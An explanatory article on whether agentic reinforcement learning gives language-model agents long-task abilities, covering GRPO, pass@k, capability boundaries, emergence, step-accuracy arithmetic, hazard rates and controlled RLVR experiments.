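# Can reinforcement learning give AI agents long-task abilities that short benchmarks do not show?

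## What agentic reinforcement learning is, and three meanings of a new ability

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in software called a harness. The harness runs the commands the model writes, such as web searches or shell commands, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. Agentic reinforcement learning trains the model inside this loop. The model attempts whole tasks, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. This is now a common way to build agents for software repair, web search and other work that takes many steps.

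Researchers disagree about what the training does. It may give a model abilities it lacked, including some that tests of mathematics, coding puzzles or question answering would not detect. Or it may mostly make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The disagreement is partly about words, because people use "new ability" and "emergent ability" for claims that need quite different evidence.

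### How the training works

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and picks up facts, languages and programming in the process. Then, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or stronger models supply example prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that good examples are hard to get in quantity. A person or a stronger model also has to be able to produce them. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example responses, because the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the outputs that score well.

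In early applications of reinforcement learning to language models, the reward usually came from a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for the later stages of training, replaced that network with a verification function and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This function compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs unit tests on code, and typically returns 1 or 0. Because nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, RLVR could in principle arrive at solutions that no human demonstrated.

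Much of this research uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. (That paper still scored outputs with a learned reward model; later work combined GRPO with automatic checkers.) Suppose the problem is a software bug and the model gets ten attempts at it, the group size in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* by Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), who used a variant of GRPO. One update then goes like this:

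1. The current model makes ten separate attempts at the same bug.
2. The checker scores each attempt. Say three pass, so the rewards are three 1s and seven 0s.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average (0.3) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.46). Each success gets an "advantage" of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become a little more probable and the tokens in the failed ones a little less. A clipping rule keeps any single update small, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

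The training program then repeats the cycle on other problems with the updated model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network of similar size to estimate how good an average attempt would be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

If all ten attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 3% of the time has about a 26% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is about 1%. Golubev and colleagues discarded groups of attempts that all received the same reward, and in the second stage of training they also removed problems that the model had never solved. So if RL does enable a model to solve very hard problems, it has to do so indirectly,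 through what the model learns from problems it already sometimes solves.

### A maths problem and a software bug

An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. In a maths episode, the model receives a problem, writes its reasoning and an answer, and gets a score. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, but nothing outside the model responds while it writes. Zhang and colleagues treat this single-response training as a decision problem with one step.

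In the software episodes used by Golubev and colleagues, the model first sees a bug report from GitHub, the code-sharing site. It cannot see the full state of the computer, which includes the files, the source code and the running programs, so it has to run commands to learn what it needs. It might list a directory, search for a function name, open a file, change some lines, run the program, read an error message and change the lines again. Each command is an action, and the computer's output is an observation that the model reads before it acts again. The tests run only after the model ends the episode with a "submit" command. The reward is 1 if the patch passes them and 0 if it does not, apart from a small deduction for attempts that take too many turns.

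Such an attempt can last dozens of steps and fill a context of more than a hundred thousand tokens, and the delayed reward makes it hard to tell which steps contributed to the result. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in the trajectory (the full record of the attempt), so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the step that found the bug. With enough attempts, the useless steps should average out because they also appear in failures, but this takes more time and compute when episodes are longer.

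The contrast is also a reason to suspect that short tests miss something. A maths problem doesn't test whether a model can react to an unexpected error message or follow a plan over forty commands. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal, and they argue that no single-step benchmark reveals these failures. If RL on long episodes fixes some of them, performance could improve greatly on agentic tasks but barely change on a maths exam. The survey's description of the failures doesn't show whether RL fixes them, which has to be tested empirically.

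### The precedent of games

Much of the expectation that RL will create new behaviour comes from games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successors reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that many people assumed RLVR would likewise lead language models to find strategies of their own.

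OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the more vivid case because its rewards were simple. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of simulated agents into a small physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents received no reward for touching a box.

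At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the far edge of the area. The researchers expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because a quirk of the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on an object. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

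There is good reason to doubt that this carries over directly to language models. The hide-and-seek agents learned their behaviour from scratch, so they could not have known how to ride boxes before training. A language model is pretrained on much of the internet. If it starts checking its own work after RL, the base model may already have done so in, say, one attempt out of fifty, and RL may only have made the habit common. The tasks also differ. In hide-and-seek, each team's new trick gave the other team a new problem, so the game kept getting harder throughout training. A typical RLVR run uses a fixed list of tasks, such as the 7,249 software tasks that Golubev and colleagues had.

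Pretraining also helps, though. An agent that typed random characters would never repair a Python program, so GRPO would have no successes to reinforce, but a pretrained model succeeds now and then. Yue and colleagues are sceptical of RLVR on single-answer problems because they found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. Yet they name interaction with an environment over several turns as one of the changes that might produce new abilities, so the sceptics' best-known result leaves the agentic case open.

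### Pass@k, or what a model can do at all

To tell new abilities from better use of existing ones, researchers need to know what the base model could do before training, even if only rarely. Ordinary accuracy can miss rare successes, so researchers usually measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the two measures can differ. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. On three of the problems printed as examples in the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex would almost always fail the last problem if given one attempt, but at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

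They also gave the standard way to estimate pass@k. Run the model n times on a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that succeed. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k attempts that contain no success, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one. A benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems.

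If a model solves a problem in 2 of 64 attempts, its pass@1 is 2/64, or 3.1%. Pass@16 is the chance that 16 attempts drawn at random from the 64 include at least one success. The chance that both successes are among the 48 attempts left out is (48 × 47) / (64 × 63), or about 0.56, so pass@16 is about 44%. Pass@32 is about 75%, and pass@64 is 100% because it includes every attempt. Putting the measured success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives about 40% for pass@16. Chen and colleagues warn that this method is biased (on average, its estimates are too low).

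With this measure, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, turn the dispute into definitions. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems that it solves at least once under unlimited resampling. Training achieves capability expansion if the trained model's set contains a problem that the base model's set does not. It achieves an efficiency improvement on a problem if both models can solve it and the trained one does so more often. They point out that a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% fits either story. Three imaginary training runs on a test of ten problems show how:

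| What training changes | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on every problem goes from 30% to 60% | 30% → 60% | about 100% → about 100% |
| The model always solved three problems and now always solves six | 30% → 60% | 30% → 60% |
| The model solved every problem 30% of the time; now it always solves six and never the other four | 30% → 60% | about 100% → 60% |

The top row shows only an efficiency gain. The boundary expands in the middle row, and in the bottom row it shrinks while the headline score doubles.

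In practice, the boundary is less clear than its definition suggests. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any solution by luck, and nearly every problem would lie inside the boundary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use a number of attempts that a laboratory can run, such as 128 or 1,024. With any such limit, an experimenter can wrongly conclude that a model can't solve a problem. For example, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average still has about a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem able to solve a problem when it can't. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Guessing code that passes a full set of tests is much harder.

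The number of turns also matters for agents, because some problems need a second search that depends on the result of the first. Zhai and colleagues therefore also vary the interaction budget T, the maximum number of turns per attempt, in a metric they call PASS@(k,T). *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the gains from agentic RL depend on a large interaction budget.

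### What people mean by "emergent"

The word "emergent" came into this debate from an earlier one about scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, the accuracy of GPT-3 models stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 13 billion parameters.

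Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute most such jumps to how researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with independent probability p, it earns credit with probability p to the fifth power. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 8% to 59% to 95%. The same progress looks gradual if we count wrong tokens instead, since the average per answer falls from 2 to 0.5 to 0.05. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of token errors, the jumps became smooth curves. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

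Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. They called this an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold, since an answer counts only once it becomes the model's top choice. When they scored the probability that the LaMDA models gave to the right option, the jumps they tested disappeared. That is a strong answer for those tasks, but it doesn't settle the question, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work does not fully dispel the notion of emergence. Gradual underlying improvement is also of little use to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. Agentic benchmarks are mostly scored with one all-or-nothing verdict at the end of a long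 attempt, so a sudden rise in an agent's score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model.

The word "emergent" has since come into wider use. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes a section on reasoning models trained with RL. For these models, researchers now often compare the same model before and after training, rather than a small model with a large one. In discussions of agentic RL, "emergent" can now refer to at least three claims.

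**Capability expansion** is the claim that the trained model solves problems outside the base model's boundary. To support it, an experimenter samples both models many times on the same problems, with the same harness and interaction budget, and finds problems that only the trained model solves. These should clearly outnumber the problems that only the base model solves, because chance alone will produce some of each. The test should also avoid underestimating the base model. Golubev and colleagues found that their starting model failed mainly because it followed instructions poorly and wrote badly formatted commands. If a model fails every attempt at a problem for that reason, the problem counts as outside its boundary, even though a little practice with the format might let the model solve it.

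**Benchmark divergence** means that scores on agentic tasks rise much more than scores on non-agentic benchmarks would predict. The evidence would be that the two kinds of score normally rise together across models, but RL-trained models score well above that trend on agentic tasks. The main thing to control for is the harness, since Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better one. If a developer improves the model and the harness in the same release, the resulting divergence may owe little to training.

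An **untargeted skill** is an ability that the developer did not specifically train for but that appears anyway. This claim is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because it requires knowing what the training contained. In hide-and-seek, the whole reward fits into a few lines, so box riding clearly qualifies. But companies rarely publish the full list of tasks they use to train a commercial model.

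The idea that RL gives agents long-task abilities that short benchmarks do not show combines expansion with divergence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose RL raises an agent's score on long software tasks from 5% to 60% while its maths score stays the same. The two kinds of benchmark have diverged, but the base model may already have been able to solve every one of those software tasks occasionally. Expansion can also happen without divergence. For example, training on mathematics might enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, and raise its maths benchmark scores by the expected amount.

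Untargeted gains and expansion can also occur separately. The RL stage in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two English-language test sets, GSM8K and MATH, but accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese test, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. On GSM8K and MATH, the training improved the majority answer across attempts but left pass@k unchanged. The paper shows no pass@k curve for CMATH, so the gain there may or may not be expansion. If a developer builds a thousand practice tasks for one skill and the trained model solves tasks its base model never could, the training has expanded the boundary without producing any untargeted skill.

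## The arithmetic of long tasks: how small gains per step become large gains in length

Reinforcement learning could let an agent complete long tasks without teaching it anything that looks new on a short test. Making each step slightly more reliable would be enough, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps.

### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a task has H steps, the agent has to get every one of them right, and it gets any single step right with probability p. As with the five-token answers in the debate about emergence, it then gets everything right with probability p^H. To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives

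H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, H is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Step accuracy p | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | about 22 steps | 37% |
| 0.995 | about 138 steps | about 45 steps | 61% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | about 223 steps | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the score on a one-step test but makes the horizon ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Each halving adds less to the one-step score than the one before (99%, 99.5%, 99.75%), which looks like a slowdown. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025)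 therefore argues that short benchmarks can make progress seem to stall while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially. The paper connects this to the steady doubling of task length reported by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

Sinha and colleagues call the formula illustrative because it assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. Coding agents can often recover from a mistake, for example by fixing a line after a test fails, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But it is too optimistic if errors become more likely as the task goes on, or if long tasks need skills that short ones don't.

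### Two models on a 100-step task

Take two models with step accuracies of 0.90 and 0.97. They could be the same model before and after RL.

| | p = 0.90 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step test | 90% | 97% |
| 50% horizon | about 7 steps | about 23 steps |
| 100-step task, one attempt | 0.003% | 4.8% |
| 100-step task, pass@64 | 0.2% | 96% |

This example can fit all three meanings of a new ability. The benchmarks diverge, since a seven-point gain on the short test comes with a success rate about 1,800 times higher on the long task. It also looks like capability expansion. If each model were sampled 64 times, the weaker one would almost certainly never succeed, and the stronger one would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even with 1,024 attempts, the weaker model would have only a 2.7% chance of solving the task at least once. It would need roughly 117,000 attempts to match the 96%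 chance that the stronger model has with 64.

Whether success on 100-step tasks is also an untargeted skill depends on the training. GRPO could hardly train the weaker model on these tasks directly, because only about one in 3,800 groups of ten attempts would contain a success. But the model already succeeds on 35% of ten-step tasks of the same kind, so GRPO would have plenty of successes to reinforce there. If the developer trained only on those shorter tasks and step accuracy rose to 0.97 everywhere, the model would begin to succeed on 100-step tasks without having trained on any.

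Under the strict definition of the capability boundary, which allows unlimited resampling, the ability isn't new, because the weaker model solves the task about once in 38,000 attempts. A more practical test is to grade each step as it happens and let the model redo the ones it gets wrong. The weaker model needs 1.11 tries per step on average, so it would finish the whole task in about 111 step attempts. If an experiment confirmed this, it would be misleading to say that the training taught the model a new ability. "New" would still fairly describe what the agent can now do unattended, since most real work doesn't come with a checker for every step, and tasks such as negotiations can't be rerun 117,000 times.

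A model can score 90% on a one-step test because it gets every kind of step right nine times out of ten, or because it always gets nine kinds right and always fails the tenth. If a long task includes the tenth kind, the second model will fail no matter how many times anyone samples it or lets it redo a step. Training that fixed the missing step would give the model a new ability, not just make it more reliable. The short test gives both models the same score, so calling a gain "mere reliability" requires evidence that the base model could sometimes do every necessary step.

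### A task that is nothing but execution

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task when they are given the plan and all the knowledge they need. The knowledge was in a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan came one word at a time, and at each turn the model only had to look up the word's value, add it to the running total and report the new total.

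The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 0.99, it would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge and the first-turn scores were almost the same. This supports the section's central claim that models a one-step test barely separates can differ widely in how long they can continue.

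The researchers also tested each part of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Models therefore seem to have difficulty keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

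### Errors that breed errors

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, which breaks the assumption of a constant p. A longer context might be harder to use whatever it contains, or the model's earlier mistakes might make further mistakes more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations, since a transcript full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

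Increasing model size helped with only one of the two problems. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. In contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out reasoning before each answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong.

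That result matters for RL because RL trained these models to think in this way. Sinha and colleagues propose that RL may have made the models focus on getting the answer right rather than continuing the transcript. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Showing non-thinking models only their most recent turns also reduced the problem, which supports this second explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it didn't compare the same model before and after RL.

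The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest non-thinking models failed beyond about six. Among the thinking models of 2025, which are now old, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these lengths imply step accuracies of about 99.99% for GPT-5, 99.95% for Claude and 99.8% for Gemini. A one-step test would need thousands of questions to tell them apart. A list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel rather than in sequence, but the researchers saw a similar benefit from thinking with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut.

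Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in real agents. They examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions that require tools and web search), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. They made these judgements by reading transcripts, without an intervention to show that the earlier errors caused the later ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) did intervene on models' earlier answers in long-form writing, and again found that length and past errors each harm performance.

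Thinking does not seem to remove the effect in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by giving them one or two wrong solutions to a problem, telling them to check these, and asking for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of difficult problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 hardly changed on that set (89% to 88%) but lost about six points on the 2025 problems. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. A model probably copies a failed attempt at the same problem more readily than an old total in a list, and an agent debugging a program has many failed attempts in its context.

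### No single step accuracy

Later experiments suggest that p varies even within a simple task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process 400 records in a row and scored several parts of each answer separately. Errors in recognising a repeated record rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats were further from their originals. Errors in handling the current record showed no clear rise. The model also had to number the records, and it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to one of its past counts, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected itself. When each message was preceded by a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. In this test, the assumption that errors are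 permanent therefore held only without the reminders.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through a sequence of 196 dependent tool calls. At a step accuracy of 0.99, the formula predicts success about 14% of the time. With one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%, which implies a step accuracy of about 0.9975. Another 71 runs gave no answer, some of them aborted during development. Counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied step accuracy to about 0.992.

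The same study gives better reasons to doubt that p is constant. Seven long runs skipped the same stretch of the procedure, rounds 40 to 47, which independent errors would almost never produce. Success also collapsed when the software stopped feeding the model's earlier reasoning back to it, although the weights were the same, so step accuracy depends on the harness as well as the model. But keeping more context isn't always better. *LEAD* (2026) reports that long chains of simple steps become more reliable when the steps are isolated from each other, provided the model keeps enough local context to correct its errors.

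### Do agents have a half-life?

Nobody knows how many steps a real software task has or which ones count. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures length by the time a skilled human needs, and proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human-minute (a constant "hazard rate"). The success rate then falls exponentially with task length. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

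This is p^H with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the task length for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise, and found that an exponential curve fitted the results of METR's agents about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

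In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A reanalysis of the METR data had used the Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimate was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant hazard implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to about nine minutes and 6% success on 40-hour tasks. With k = 0.6, the agent is 99% reliable only up to about half a minute, but succeeds on 20% of 40-hour tasks. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon some twenty times longer, so he regards such estimates as deeply uncertain.

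A falling hazard might mean that agents settle into a task or repair their errors, which would be encouraging, but it could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It then completes 45% of one-hour tasks. From that figure, a constant hazard would predict 20% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 36% because nearly all of its successes come from the easier half. The hazard measured across all tasks falls with task length, even though it is constant within each task.

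Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't rule out a rising hazard within tasks, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task instead. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs as to succeed once on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during the task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long. Applying this to METR's records, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. The estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older of two data releases.

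That reverses Ord's revised view, but the evidence is fragile. In the newer release, the result disappears for the strongest models when Zhao keeps only tasks that people were actually timed on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued for another hour. The data would look the same if two-hour tasks were more than twice as hard for an AI. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it. A cleaner test would run agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

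### Different gains with the same success rate

Even if p^H described long tasks perfectly, we could not use it to tell what RL had changed. For example, training might raise the earlier agent, with its step accuracy of 0.90, from 0.003% to 4.8% success on the 100-step task. The agent may now get 97% of steps right. It may instead still make an error on one step in ten, but notice and repair 70% of those errors before they do damage. Or it may have found a way to do the task in 29 steps with the same step accuracy, which would give a success rate of about 4.7% (0.90^29).

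Only the first of these changes would raise the model's score on a one-step test. Better recovery and shorter routes would leave that score at 90%, so they are stronger candidates for abilities that short benchmarks miss entirely. Less self-conditioning would not change the score either, because a one-step test has no earlier errors for the model to react to. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Researchers have to compare the same model's steps before and after training, including how often it recovers from an error, to find out which of these changes RL produces.

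## Controlled experiments on single-answer mathematics and code

Most comparisons of a model before and after RL use maths and coding problems, because sampling hundreds of single answers takes little compute and a program can check them. Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in April 2025. It started a dispute about what RLVR adds and whether pass@k is a good way to measure it.

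### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, they used versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. They added two models with stronger competition scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two coding models, and a model for maths problems with pictures. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on most of the maths benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones. The base models received the same prompts as the trained models, with no worked examples.

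With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, RL gave a lead of nearly 30 points with one attempt, but that lead disappeared as attempts increased. The coding results, where lucky guesses are rare, followed the same pattern.

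The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. Of the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a listed range of LiveCodeBench coding problems, the starting model solved four that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved one that the starting model missed.

They also ran their own training, with Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and kept 821 others for testing:

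| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the test gain at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss at k = 256 came afterwards.

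The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six related algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and the best reached 28.1% on the test problems with one attempt, far below the 69.1% that the base model reached with 256. They write that base models consistently win when the number of attempts, k, is large. However, at k = 256, three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model on the test problems, and all six did on MATH500, a 500-problem test set. The margins were one to six problems, so they are not evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they also show no clear shrinkage at that stage of training.

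### Would the base model have written the same solutions?

After training, a model could solve the same problems as before but by new methods. Yue and colleagues tested for this using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). They took two AIME problems, had the base and trained models write 16 responses each, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the trained model was writing the kind of text the base model already tended to write.

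Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity barely changes when a single step is unlikely. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that starts that idea a probability of one in a thousand. That token makes the whole solution a thousand times less likely but raises its perplexity by only about 0.7%. The test can therefore show that trained models write in a familiar style, but not that every decisive step was already likely under the base model.

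Distillation, in which a student model learns by imitating a stronger teacher's solutions, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model along the whole pass@k curve, whereas the RL-trained version did not. This is a useful control because it shows that training can raise pass@k at large k and that the metric can detect the improvement. However, the teacher's solutions bring in information from outside the model, while an RLVR reward indicates only whether an answer was right.

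In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, RLVR training did not increase the share of single-answer problems that the models could solve within about a thousand attempts. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that the reasoning capacity of current RLVR models is bounded by that of their base models. Many of the runs trained on GSM8K and MATH, where the base models left little room for improvement. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, already solves 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts.

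### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection is that pass@k gives base models too much credit in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and made further mistakes, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. Over 1,024 attempts, a model has many chances to reach a correct answer by luck.

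Their stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution three times. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to K = 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model predates that exam and can't have memorised it. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva.

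Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers could improve a model's reasoning even though the checker does not evaluate that reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed attempts reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. With GRPO's normalisation, a correctly reasoned attempt gets an average advantage of about +1.5 and a flawed one about −0.4, so RLVR should make sound reasoning more common. The argument holds whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. It is compatible with the base model already producing sound reasoning occasionally.

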